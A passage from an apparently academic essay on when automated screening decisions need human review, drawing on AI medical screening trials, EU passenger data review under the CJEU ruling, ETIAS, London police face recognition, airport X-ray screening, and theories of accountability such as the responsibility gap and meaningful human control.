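American regulators have since authorised other such programs, and Medicare, the public insurer for older people, pays for their use. Scotland's eye screening programme has used software for years to clear images that show no disease, while the UK National Screening Committee's *Safety first approach to AI in screening* (2021) described an ongoing review of whether to use AI in the NHS eye screening programme.

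A program that works by itself can also reach people who would otherwise miss the test. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young Americans with diabetes to either an AI eye examination during a regular diabetes appointment or a referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the first group had completed an examination, compared with 22% of the second. Part of this benefit came from sparing people a second appointment, but a clinic can give a result during the first one only if it doesn't have to wait for a specialist to read the image.

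### When there is nobody to read the image

Where specialists are scarce, the alternative to a machine's decision may be a result that comes months late, or no screening at all. Most arguments about human authority are based instead on comparing a machine's decision with a human's.

Suppose a district X-rays 10,000 adults, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and its only radiologist has time to read 2,000 of the X-rays. Even if she never made a mistake, she would find about 20 cases. A program with 90% sensitivity would flag 90 of the cases, and even one with 50% sensitivity would flag 50. A rule that a human must read every X-ray would leave 8,000 people without any reading. That doesn't seem to respect them, even if each person is owed a human judgment, because they wouldn't receive one.

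But the program may only move the shortage from the clinic to the laboratory. With a specificity of 60%, it would also flag 3,960 healthy people. If the laboratory could do only 1,000 tests and chose people at random from those flagged, it would find about 22 cases, barely more than the radiologist. It should test people with the highest scores first. A human reviewer can also be more useful when a program chooses what she reviews. If the radiologist read 2,000 of the flagged X-rays, she would see about 44 of the 100 cases instead of 20.

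A fair objection is that radiologist shortages are partly a political choice. A government that can buy software may feel less pressure to train radiologists, and poor patients could end up with machines while rich ones see doctors. These risks are a good reason to keep training people and to review the arrangement regularly, but they don't justify withholding a working test from people who need it now. It is also harder to call the care second-class if the program is at least as accurate as the local specialists, as in Dhaka.

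A more practical worry is that nobody in the district would notice if the program stopped working well. The government could test and certify programs before clinics use them, and specialists elsewhere could read a random sample of the images. Humans would then control the rules rather than each individual case. But a country with very few radiologists may not have a health service capable of this.

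Breast screening raises a similar problem. Kristina Lång, who led Sweden's MASAI trial, planned to start a study in Ethiopia using AI to support quick assessment with bedside ultrasound. She said in Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* that many women there come in with late-stage disease and that "there are no radiologists there". The Swedish results can't be transferred to such a place, because every woman in that trial had an experienced radiologist. South Korea falls between the two, with one radiologist reading each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a study there in which detection was 13.8% higher with AI support and recalls did not change significantly.

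In richer countries, replacing one of two readers with AI would ease the shortage of radiologists, but by less than a 44% cut in reading work might suggest. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, said in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI* that more than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030. In Norway, Hovda and colleagues estimated that reading screening mammograms takes up only 9% of breast radiologists' working time, so halving it would free 4.5% of their time. They spend the rest on other work, including assessing women after a recall and examining women with symptoms. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take more time than the AI saved. The Swedish trial gives little reason to expect such a large rise, but a health service could cause one by choosing a very low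 threshold.

### What screened people want

Most people who attend screening want a human involved. Ozcan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 518 women having mammograms at a Texas medical centre. About 71% preferred AI as a second reader alongside a radiologist, and fewer than 5% accepted AI alone.

The women might have answered differently if the choice had been between AI and no screening. *Artificial intelligence and breast cancer screening in Serbia* (Jovanović, Vukićević and colleagues, 2026) describes discussions with 17 women of screening age, about half of whom had never had a mammogram. It concludes that such women might support AI if it noticeably improved their care. In separate groups, 16 radiologists and trainees agreed that AI could not replace human intelligence. These groups were too small to represent Serbian opinion. However, radiologists there described long waits and a shortage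 of specialists in small towns, so women could easily notice an improvement in care.

Studies have also given women different amounts of choice. In PRAIM, screening sites told women about the software, but an ethics committee waived the need for their consent. In EDITH, women can opt out. According to a leaflet from the University of Warwick (2026), if a woman does so before or during her appointment, two human experts will read her mammograms without AI. A programme can offer this while few women opt out, but if half did, it would need many of the radiologists that AI was meant to free for other work.

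Women's preferences could also affect how many cancers a screening programme finds. Suppose 70,000 women attend screening, and AI software tags 60% of their mammograms as normal. Judging by the PRAIM figures, if nobody read those mammograms, the programme would miss about five cancers that radiologists would have found. If 1% of the women stayed away because they didn't trust a machine to clear them, it would miss four or five more. Human readers might then prevent almost as many missed cancers by reassuring women enough to attend as by reading those mammograms. Nobody knows how many women would stay away. EDITH will record how many opt out and ask some of them why, but they will be responding to software that works alongside a human expert.

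## What human review adds in security screening

In the German mammography study, radiologists rejected about half of their program's alerts. Staff at Europe's passenger information units reject at least five out of six matches. Later diagnoses will show which alerts the radiologists were wrong to reject, but staff at the units seldom learn anything more about the passengers whose matches they rejected.

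### How a booking becomes a suspicion

The unit's computer works from the booking record, which includes the passenger's name, itinerary, baggage and means of payment. Most of this information is unverified. The computer checks the record against databases of people and objects that the authorities are seeking, such as suspects and stolen passports. It may also compare the record with criteria the unit wrote in advance, such as a late booking, a cash payment and a particular route.

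The reviewer's task depends on whether the computer matched the passenger to a name in a database or to a set of criteria. If it found his name in a database, she has to establish whether he is the same person, which a date of birth or passport number may settle. If his record fits the criteria, she has no such fact to look up and has to judge whether a late booking and a cash payment, with anything else she can find, make it reasonable to suspect him.

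The five-in-six figure became important in a challenge to Belgium's passenger data law by the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group. Belgium's constitutional court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether the directive behind the law was valid. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) cited the figure, which came from the European Commission and covers 2018 and 2019. According to the Commission, computers picked out 0.59% of passengers in 2019, or 5,900 in every million. At that five-in-six rate, reviewers would have rejected about 4,900 of them.

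Reviewers disagreed with the computer five times in six, but this isn't necessarily its error rate. Nobody searched the people they rejected to see whether any were smugglers. The remaining sixth were people the units thought the police should examine further, not proven criminals. The true positive predictive value could therefore be higher or lower than 17%.

These figures can't show whether the reviewers or the automated system is more accurate, because the reviewers' own decisions are the standard of correctness. That limits their use to people who want the more accurate of the two to decide. They are more useful to people who want a human to decide each case, because they show that without review the units would have passed on about six times as many passengers. Better data could prevent some of those mistakes more easily than review does. A regulation that the EU adopted in December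 2024 will require airlines to send passport data, including the date of birth, which could stop a traveller from being matched to a wanted man who merely shares his name.

### What the Court expects of reviewers

The judges upheld the directive, but only after reading many limits into it. They accepted that false positives and false negatives made the system less suitable for fighting crime. They held that its suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the check that people carry out afterwards. Human review is therefore one of the main reasons the system is lawful.

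The CJEU then set out what that review requires:

- Member states must give reviewers clear rules, and each unit must have objective criteria for deciding whether a match deserves further examination.
- The unit must not pass on a match unless the review produces a reasonable suspicion, or if it has reason to believe that the result is discriminatory.
- The unit must document its reviews, so that others can check whether they were lawful.
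- Where the reviewer and the computer disagree, the police and other authorities must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion.
- A person who faces a decision must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, well enough to decide whether to go to court. The authorities don't necessarily have to reveal the criteria at that stage.
- If he does go to court, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. So must he, except where state security is under threat.

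Verfassungsblog (2023) describes the guidance for reviewers as protection against both discrimination and false suspicion. The guidance also limits reviewers' discretion, so a reviewer who applies objective criteria in the same way as her colleagues gives less of the individual judgment that some people think every traveller is owed. But the criteria must also take account of "exonerating" circumstances as well as incriminating ones, which may help the man flying to his father's funeral. This could keep him from matching at all, but only if the people who wrote the criteria thought to treat a return ticket for two days later as making smuggling less likely.

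The rule that the reviewer's conclusion prevails gives her formal authority. The Court also said that units must have the staff and resources to do their reviews, which affects her effective authority. But it set no minimum time for reviewing each match and didn't require units to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

Another reason the Court gave for banning self-learning systems that change their own criteria is that they are opaque. If nobody can tell why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer may have nothing to check, and the passenger may be unable to show a court that the result was discriminatory.

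A program's failure to explain its flags matters more in security screening than in medicine. A radiologist who doesn't know why a program flagged a mammogram can still look at the breast and form her own view. At a passenger unit, the reason for the match may be nearly all the evidence there is. If a program flagged the man with the late booking without giving a reason, his reviewer would see an ordinary booking record and have no idea what was supposed to be wrong with it.

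The ruling's ban on self-learning doesn't clearly cover a model that learns from old data and then stays fixed, because such a model doesn't change its own criteria. The Court's worry about opacity would still apply to it just as well. In this field it is rarely possible to show that a model predicts better, which weakens the objection that a court shouldn't exclude a better predictor because it is hard to explain.

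*A Directive altered beyond recognition* criticizes the Court for upholding "an instrument of indiscriminate surveillance" and argues that some of its new limits have no basis in the directive's text. Green's warning that a promise of human oversight can make a doubtful system look acceptable seems to apply, although the Court didn't rely on reviewers alone. It also prohibited some searches, so nobody has to catch errors in them. Units may search only certain databases, and according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), states can't process data from all flights within the EU unless they face a genuine terrorist threat.

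### Discrimination by the reviewer

The directive prohibits criteria based on characteristics such as ethnic origin, religion and health. The Court extended the ban to criteria that look neutral but put people with those characteristics at a particular disadvantage, and told reviewers to watch for discriminatory results.

Reviewers can also introduce discrimination that wasn't in the criteria. A booking record doesn't state a passenger's religion, but a reviewer may guess it from his name, destination and travelling companions. If two men make the same late cash booking, the reviewer might take one for a holidaymaker and the other for a courier. Some legal scholars think the Court paid too little attention to this risk.

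Reviewers' bias can then affect the screening criteria. Units have to use their experience to improve the criteria, and much of that experience comes from the matches reviewers forwarded. Suppose two criteria each produce 600 matches, with equally few offenders among them. Reviewers forward 150 matches from the first criterion but only 75 from the second, because the names in the second group seem more familiar. The first criterion will look twice as productive, so the unit may keep it and drop the other, although neither is better at finding offenders. This is one way automated processing could compound discrimination, a risk Kuşkonmaz (2023) warns of in *The Grand Gala of PNR Litigations*.

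Removing the reviewer wouldn't solve the problem, since biased criteria or databases would still produce biased matches and nobody would dismiss the false ones. It would be better to test reviewers by giving them copies of the same record under different names. The documentation the Court requires should also help an inspector notice if a unit forwards matches for some groups more readily than for others.

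### Automatic approval and human refusal in ETIAS

The EU's planned travel permit, ETIAS (European Travel Information and Authorisation System), will screen visitors who don't need a visa, such as Britons and Canadians. A computer will compare each application with EU databases. *ETIAS Info Pack* (2026) lists several, covering visas, border crossings, criminal convictions and people under alert. The computer will also apply screening rules based on the applicant's age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. Applicants have little control over most of these, so the rules would probably fail Cutts's conditions for predicting future conduct.

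An applicant whose data match nothing gets the permit automatically. If there is a match, staff at a central unit run by Frontex, the EU's border agency, check whether the matching data concern the applicant. If the data do, or if doubts remain, the central unit sends the application to a national unit in one of the participating countries. Only staff there can refuse it. They must give reasons, and the applicant can appeal in that country.

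But these officials have to refuse an applicant who is under an alert that bars him from entry, so whoever entered the alert makes the real decision. If the applicant only matches the screening rules, they can't refuse him automatically and have to assess his case individually. They can also ask for more documents or invite him to an interview.

That is a substantial advantage over the passenger unit, whose staff can't ask the traveller anything. ETIAS therefore partly satisfies people who think that anyone who faces a burden is owed a human judgment, and those who would let a machine make only favourable decisions. People who want public control of the screening rules will be less satisfied if those rules stay secret.

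ETIAS has produced no results yet because it isn't running. Euronews' *Europe has officially delayed the roll-out of the ETIAS travel permit indefinitely* (2026) reported in August that the EU had given up its plan to start the system in the last quarter of 2026. According to Kurir's *Uskoro nova pravila putovanja u Evropsku uniju*, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has since told member states that it will start in 2027. The Commission says it will set the exact date once certain conditions are met. Narcity's *Les Canadiens devront payer pour voyager dans 30 pays d'Europe* says that most applicants should get an answer within minutes, which implies that no human will look at most applications.

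### Face recognition on London's streets

Live face recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with those on a watchlist. If two faces are similar enough, the system alerts an operator, who compares the images and decides whether officers should stop the person. An officer who stops someone can ask for identification, whereas a passenger unit can't easily find out whether a match was correct.

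Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials by London's Metropolitan Police for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They followed what happened after each alert:

| What happened | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts analysed | 42 |
| Alerts that staff rejected | 16 |
| Alerts that staff believed | 26 |
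| People lost in the crowd | 4 |
| People stopped | 22 |
| Stops of the wrong person | 14 |
| Stops of the right person | 8 |

Of the 22 matches that police believed and were able to check, 8 (36%) were correct. With so few stops, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 60%. Review still helped, catching 16 of the 30 known errors if all 16 rejected alerts were wrong. The other 14 errors led police to stop innocent people.

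Fussey and Murray found what they called a "presumption to intervene", in which staff tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone unless they saw a reason not to. In *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to pick the right face from a program's suggested candidates. Participants were wrong about half the time. Passport officers who did this work daily did no better than students, while specially trained examiners did better than both by about 20 percentage points. An agency therefore can't assume that experience will make its reviewers accurate. The AI Act's two-person check, from which police and border agencies may be exempt, might not help much if both reviewers mistake the same stranger for the person sought.

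The Metropolitan Police disputed the report's account of the technology and pointed out that the system wrongly flagged only about one face in 1,000. Both figures can be right, because the police figure is a share of everyone who walked past and the report's figure is a share of the people officers stopped.

Newer systems are much more accurate. According to its annual report for the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than three million faces and received about 2,000 alerts, ten of which it classed as false. Officers made 962 arrests. These are the force's own figures, but even if it missed several times as many false alerts as it reported, well over 95% of alerts would have been correct.

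An operator who believed every alert would almost always be right, which weakens the case for human review as a way to reduce errors. False alerts are also harder to catch because she would see one less than once a month. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten is too few to calculate error rates for different groups, but the imbalance is a reason to keep looking for a difference.

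Talking to the person doesn't guarantee that officers will quickly discover the error. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, says that police stopped him after a false alert near London Bridge in February 2024, kept him for more than 20 minutes and asked for his fingerprints, even though he had shown them several forms of identification. The officers had enough information to overrule the computer. A supporter of human decisions would want them to have used it, and a supporter of control over the rules might want a fixed limit on what police can do once a person's documents contradict the match.

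Choosing the threshold can matter more than any of this. The Guardian reported in December 2025 on a different British system, which police use to compare a suspect's photo with pictures of people they have previously held. Tests had shown that at some settings it produced far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people. Police leaders raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the difference, but the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained, and the leaders reversed the decision. An officer who carefully checked every match could have dismissed some of the false ones, but she couldn't have known that a higher threshold would have kept many of those people off her screen.

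### Weapons that almost never appear

A different difficulty for airport staff who check X-ray images of bags is that they hardly ever see what they are looking for. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

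People who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to report seeing something. A later experiment found a similar effect in newly trained American airport officers. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) also found it in radiologists, who missed 30% of cancers when the images were mixed in with their ordinary screening work, and 12% of the same cancers when half of the images showed cancer.

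This is a problem for anyone who wants human reviewers to find threats that a model has cleared, because those are the rarest targets. Software can make targets less rare by removing harmless bags first, but they would still be very rare. Suppose one bag in 10 million contains a bomb, and a program clears 95% of the harmless bags without clearing any bombs. One in 500,000 of the remaining bags would contain a bomb, and most screeners would still never see one in their careers.

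Airports already use a better remedy, which resembles the planted errors described earlier. Software inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message afterwards saying it was a test. If this happens with one bag in 50, threats are no longer rare for the screener. But the tests cover only the kinds of threat that somebody thought to include in the picture library.

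Software can also mark possible explosives on the screen. An airport can let the screener decide whether a marked bag is harmless, or send every marked bag for a further search regardless of the screener's judgment. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018) compared both arrangements with screening without the software, using professional screeners at two airports. Screeners detected more explosives when they could not dismiss an alarm. False alarms rose slightly, to a level the researchers thought an airport could accept.

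So in this case giving the human less authority made passengers safer, as people who favour the more accurate judge would expect. It doesn't follow that the police should stop everyone a camera picks out. A false alarm at the X-ray machine leads to a bag search that takes a few minutes, and the person searching the bag still decides whether it is dangerous.

### What agencies can't find out

A border agency could in principle estimate how many threats it misses by searching a random sample of the travellers it cleared. But it would have to search about eight million of them to find eight missed threats, whereas 5,000 cleared mammograms in the earlier example would contain about eight missed cancers.

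A screening unit may never learn that it cleared a smuggler, because a smuggler who gets through has every reason to keep quiet. European law also limits later checks. The CJEU ruled that units may reassess a cleared passenger's data only if new circumstances justify it. Units generally can't keep the data beyond six months without objective evidence that the passenger poses a risk. These limits protect millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but they also prevent a unit from comparing its old clearances with later convictions.

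Even flagged cases provide incomplete evidence of whether a prediction was right. If officers turn a man away at the gate, nobody learns what he would have done at his destination. If they search him and find nothing, he may be innocent, or he may be testing whether cash tickets still attract attention. A fall in the number of smugglers caught could mean that screening has deterred smugglers or that they have found a way around it. Greece's border tests for COVID-19 avoided much of this uncertainty because a laboratory gave each tested traveller a result and the virus does not deliberately evade detection.

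Even when agencies have test results, they often keep them secret. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake bombs and weapons past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The public learned of this only through a leak. Publishing such results can help attackers, but if an agency never publishes them, the public can't check a minister's claims that its human safeguards work.

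The lack of data weakens all four views, though not equally. Those who would give the decision to the more accurate judge can't reliably tell which judge that is. Those who would vary authority with the kind of decision need at least rough counts of the errors that reviewers correct and introduce, and those who would control only the rules need results to know when a rule has failed. The argument that a traveller is owed a human judgment doesn't depend on such numbers, so it is the least affected. But its supporters can't promise that the judgment will be good or that it will make anyone safer.

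Tests can fill part of the gap. Britain's National Physical Laboratory had volunteers on a watchlist walk past police cameras, and reported in 2023 that the system recognised about 89% of them at the recommended setting. A passenger unit could insert invented bookings, some innocent and some modelled on past smuggling cases, and count how many the computer matched and how many of those the reviewers then dismissed. It could also have two reviewers judge the same match independently. But the invented smugglers would all use methods the unit already knew, so it could pass every test and still miss someone using a new one.

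## Whether a human final decision secures accountability

A screening unit that passes every test will still make mistakes, and people will want someone to answer for those mistakes. Supporters of human final authority think a human reviewer can do that.

People want accountability to provide someone who can explain the decision, someone who can correct it, and someone they can fairly blame or hold liable. A human reviewer may fill only some of these roles.

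Suppose the man who booked late and paid in cash misses his father's funeral because an officer stopped him. The officer can explain that his booking matched a criterion and that she didn't believe his story. She may not know why the criterion exists or how many innocent people it picks out. The people who wrote it should know, but he will never meet them.

According to Chiodo and colleagues, a human who only approves the final result is easy to identify afterwards but can explain little of how the system reached it. Having the human answer many questions along the way leaves a better record of the reasoning but makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error. They call this trade-off unavoidable, which seems too strong for a fixed program, because an agency that keeps the inputs can rerun the program with one of the human's answers changed and see what difference it makes.

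A human final decision helps most with correction, at least while the case is still open. If the officer believes the man in time, he catches his plane. Once the plane has left, no one can put things right. The officer also can't change the criterion, which will stop the next mourner too.

Blame should also be separated from compensation. An agency can compensate the man even if nobody behaved badly, but fair blame requires more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only causal control over what happened, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. An officer with 200 flags to check in a morning may not have had much opportunity.

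### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody is responsible. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can predict and control what it does. If a machine changes its behaviour as it learns, its maker can no longer predict what it will do. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face what he called a responsibility gap.

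Philosophers who accept that there is a responsibility gap disagree about what follows from it. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that armies shouldn't use autonomous weapons, because someone must be responsible for deaths in war. John Danaher has argued that a gap can be welcome, because it spares people the burden of choices in which every option is terrible.

Others deny that the machines create a responsibility gap. Deborah Johnson replied in 2015 that whether a gap arises depends on how people assign responsibility, since they can refuse to use a system until somebody agrees to answer for it. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made a similar proposal for weapons, in which a high-ranking person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

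Medical screening only partly fits Matthias's description. In the earlier example, a health board couldn't predict which women its program would miss, but it could expect to miss about 160 of 800 cancers. If the board goes ahead, it accepts roughly that many misses and can be asked to defend the number. It is harder to assign responsibility for a failure that nobody tested for, such as a new scanner that doubles the misses. In that case, the board is to blame only if it should have been checking.

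When a human reviewer has no real chance of catching an AI system's error, putting her name on the decision makes the lack of accountability harder to see, because she appears to be accountable.

### Blaming the nearest human

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the nearest human operator in an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

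One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Much of the blame fell on them, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at that altitude.

The Uber crash described earlier is similar. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Uber hadn't programmed the car to recognise a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, so its classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" for about four seconds. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The company paid the victim's family in a private settlement, without a court finding it at fault.

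The driver was allegedly watching her phone, which would make her partly to blame, but Elish's argument requires only that her share of the blame was larger than her share of the control. Chiodo and colleagues mention a similar case in security screening, in which two guns got past a stadium's automated scanning system and the explanation was "human error". Green's claim that human oversight shields agencies describes the same problem from the agency's side.

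Courts could divide the blame. Chiodo and colleagues suggest learning from British cases in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and the workers developed a deadly cancer. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused the cancer, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament soon changed the rule to let these workers claim the full amount from any one of the employers, which mattered when the others had gone out of business. Either rule could help a woman whose cancer a radiologist and a program both missed. A court can estimate exposure to asbestos from years of work, but it has no comparable way to measure a radiologist's share of a decision she made with a program.

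### Two conditions for meaningful human control

Responsibility may require more than a human's presence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for what they call meaningful human control. They started from the debate about autonomous weapons but intend the conditions to apply more widely.

The first is tracking, which requires a system, including the people who work in it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system's behaviour would change to match. Their example of failure is a program that learned to tell photos of wolves from photos of huskies. It gave the right answers but relied on snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A mammography program could make the same mistake if it learned that images from one hospital's scanner were more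 likely to show cancer.

The second condition, tracing, requires that what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who designs or uses it. That person must have understood what the system could do and that others could rightly hold them responsible for its effects. They need not have been in control at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he hits someone, but he is responsible because he chose to drink.

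Radiologists in Norway spend a median of 25 seconds on each mammogram. They want to recall women who have cancer and leave the others alone, and they help the system track those reasons only if their answer would differ from the program's when the program is wrong. In the small Nottingham study, readers did much worse on the cancers that the program had missed than when they read the same cases without it, so for those women, adding the program made the readers less responsive to the evidence.

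She also meets only part of the tracing condition. She knows that people will hold her responsible, but she may not know which tumours the program tends to miss. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think operators have a duty to check beforehand that a system will let them do their job properly. A radiologist who never asked about the program's errors therefore bears some responsibility. If she asked and got no answer, or warned that she needed more time, the responsibility traces back to whoever set up her work that way. Experts may need only 25 seconds for a clear image, so the short time doesn't prove that anyone did wrong.

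The official who set the threshold could satisfy both conditions without ever looking at a mammogram, because the reasons a system tracks can be a policy-maker's. Suppose she chose the threshold because she thought a missed cancer was about 40 times as bad as a needless recall, and she would lower it if someone persuaded her that the figure was closer to 60. The system then tracks her reasons, but it no longer does if a new scanner shifts the scores and nobody tells her. And if she approved a threshold of 9.8 without knowing how many women it would recall or how many cancers it would miss, the results don't trace back to her understanding, and perhaps not to anyone's.

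So a system can satisfy the conditions without anyone deciding individual cases, and having a human decide every case doesn't guarantee that it will. The conditions leave open how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people will disagree about whose reasons are relevant. A passenger system might follow its designers' reasons perfectly and still take no account of a funeral, the reason that matters most to the man it stops. They also accept that a system under meaningful human control may pursue bad goals. A more practical difficulty is that several people in a large organisation may each understand part of a system while nobody understands how the parts fit together.

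### An error that no radiologist could see

This happened in England's breast screening programme, though no predictive model was involved. On 2 May 2018, the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced that around 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 had missed their final screening since 2009. According to Healthcare IT News' *IT error wrongly attributed to breast screening incident in England, review finds*, he said that between 135 and 270 of them might have had their lives shortened. Officials had told him that a computer algorithm had caused the problem. The algorithm randomly chose whether to add slightly younger or slightly older women to each group invited, as part of a trial called AgeX.

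The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that the code had worked as designed and that most of the problem came from one sentence in a document. Since the late 1980s, screening units had invited women in batches every three years, by year of birth. A woman first invited in the year she turned 50 could expect her last invitation in the year she turned 68, sometimes while she was still 67. In November 2013, a new specification required units to continue inviting women "until they reach the age of 71". It seems that nobody responsible for the document realised that this differed from what the units were doing. No minister had decided on a change, nobody altered the computer systems, and letters to women still said that invitations would stop at 70. Officials repeated the sentence in later versions.

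In 2017, officials noticed that the trial's code was excluding some women aged 69. They then applied the 2013 sentence to the whole programme, including women from as early as 2009. This produced a list of about 196,000 women, some 117,000 of whom were on it only because of that sentence. The review concluded that about 5,000 women had actually missed an invitation over nine years, because of staff errors with unwieldy computer systems, delays at local units, and a mismatch between the code and the way units invited women.

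No radiologist could have noticed any of this, because a woman without an invitation has no mammogram to read. Staff who prepared the batches checked the names on their lists but did not check for missing names. They also ran monthly reports to find overdue women, but they had to enter a maximum age, so a report could repeat a mistake about age. The national performance measure referred to women aged "53 to 70" without specifying whether that range ended on a woman's 70th birthday or the day before her 71st.

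Many humans had final authority here, from the radiologists to the minister, but accountability was still poor. The first public explanation was wrong. None of the three national bodies involved could say how the 2013 document had been approved. In an internal review, Public Health England also blamed a mismatch between the specification and the computer systems, but it interviewed only its own staff and the trial's leaders. The independent review called it a matter of debate whether the specification had changed the policy, yet a later ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2018) said that the specification "inadvertently changed the policy".

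The programme offered women another screening, but it also frightened many who hadn't missed one. The minister apologised, and the review found that no single person was at fault and that the programme had no "senior responsible owner".

One smaller error was much easier to trace. In 2009, the company that maintained the software questioned which date the trial's code should use to work out women's ages. The government's manager for that software confirmed the choice by email. That choice later caused the code to exclude a small number of women who should have been invited. The email showed who had made the decision and that someone had raised the problem.

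### When a doctor and a program disagree

Accountability looks simpler when a doctor sees the program's recommendation and rejects it. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of internal bleeding. A well-tested program recommends a full dose of blood thinners. An experienced doctor, Dr Parker, would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. Medical guidelines leave the choice open.

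One view is that the doctor should defer to the program because it has learned from many more patients. But she has seen that this patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with the drug, information the program may not have. Many laws and guidelines instead require that she be able to overrule the program. They don't specify when she should, and doctors who overrule too readily lose the benefit of a good program. Pozzi and colleagues mention a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, in England, in which five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system.

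A third answer is to ask another doctor whenever the first disagrees with the program. European breast screening often does this when two radiologists disagree. It works less well for Dr Parker, because treatment for a clot can't wait long and the second doctor might recommend something different again.

It also leaves out the cases in which the doctor and the program agree and are both wrong. Suppose each would miss 20 of 100 cancers. If their errors are unrelated, they will both miss about four and disagree about 32, which a second doctor will review. If they tend to miss the same difficult cancers, they might both miss 15 and disagree about only ten. Almost four times as many cancers would then be missed without a review, even though the doctor and the program agree more often. Requiring reasons only from doctors who disagree with the program therefore leaves these shared errors unchecked,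 as well as making agreement easier.

Pozzi and colleagues would have the doctor ask what each disagreement with the program is about, rather than follow a standard procedure for all of them. Her judgment and the program's recommendation may rest on different evidence, different weightings of the same evidence, or different values placed on the risks of a clot and a bleed. Dr Parker might settle on a short course of the drug, which neither she nor the program had first suggested.

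This is sensible advice for a doctor at a bedside, but a radiologist with 25 seconds can rarely follow it. It also makes accountability harder in one respect, because there is no standard procedure to check the doctor's actions against afterwards. A short note about the disagreement would help. If Dr Parker writes that the patient feared another bleed, a colleague can later judge whether that was a good reason, even if the treatment goes badly.

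### What liability rewards

The threat of a lawsuit gives Dr Parker another reason to agree with the program. If she ignores its advice and the patient dies of the clot, a lawyer will ask her why.

Malpractice law usually compares a doctor's care with what competent colleagues would have done. W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in 2019 that this gives American doctors a reason to ignore a program that recommends an unusual treatment, even when the program is right. An experiment by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer (2021) suggests that jurors may apply the standard less predictably. American adults who read about an injured patient judged a doctor more favourably if she had accepted a program's advice to give standard care. She got no similar benefit from rejecting its advice to give unusual care and giving standard care instead. The participants were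 answering a survey, whereas a real jury would hear from experts and the doctor.

In screening, the two kinds of mistake rarely carry the same legal risk. A woman may sue over a cancer the radiologist missed, but seldom over a needless recall. Border officers have an even stronger reason to accept flags. The reviewer in the earlier example spared 720 people but also cleared ten real cases. If one of those ten could end her career and nobody will thank her for the 720, her safest course is to clear no one, and the agency would be paying for a review that changes nothing.

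One remedy is to make the institution or the developer pay, whether or not the reviewer made a mistake. A revised EU directive, which covers software, lets people injured by defective products claim from the maker without proving carelessness, if the product goes on sale after 9 December 2026. They still have to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, although courts may presume this in some complex cases. A program that misses about as many cancers as its developer said it would may not count as defective, so many women with missed cancers would get nothing. A government could cover them with a compensation fund, as several countries do for vaccine injuries. The directive wouldn't help a man who missed a funeral, because it doesn't cover that kind of harm.

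This kind of compensation ensures that people who are harmed get paid, but it doesn't provide anyone to blame. It might also make reviewers careless, so a hospital would still need to discipline a radiologist who approved images without looking at them.

### What institutions can supply

An institution can meet much of the demand for an explanation by keeping good logs. For each case, it could record the version of the program, the score, the threshold, what the reviewer saw before deciding, how long she took and what happened to the person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) calls this kind of record a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the original data to the effects of the action. The log should also show how rules are approved. The English programme had records of individual women but no record of how a sentence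 that applied to all of them was approved.

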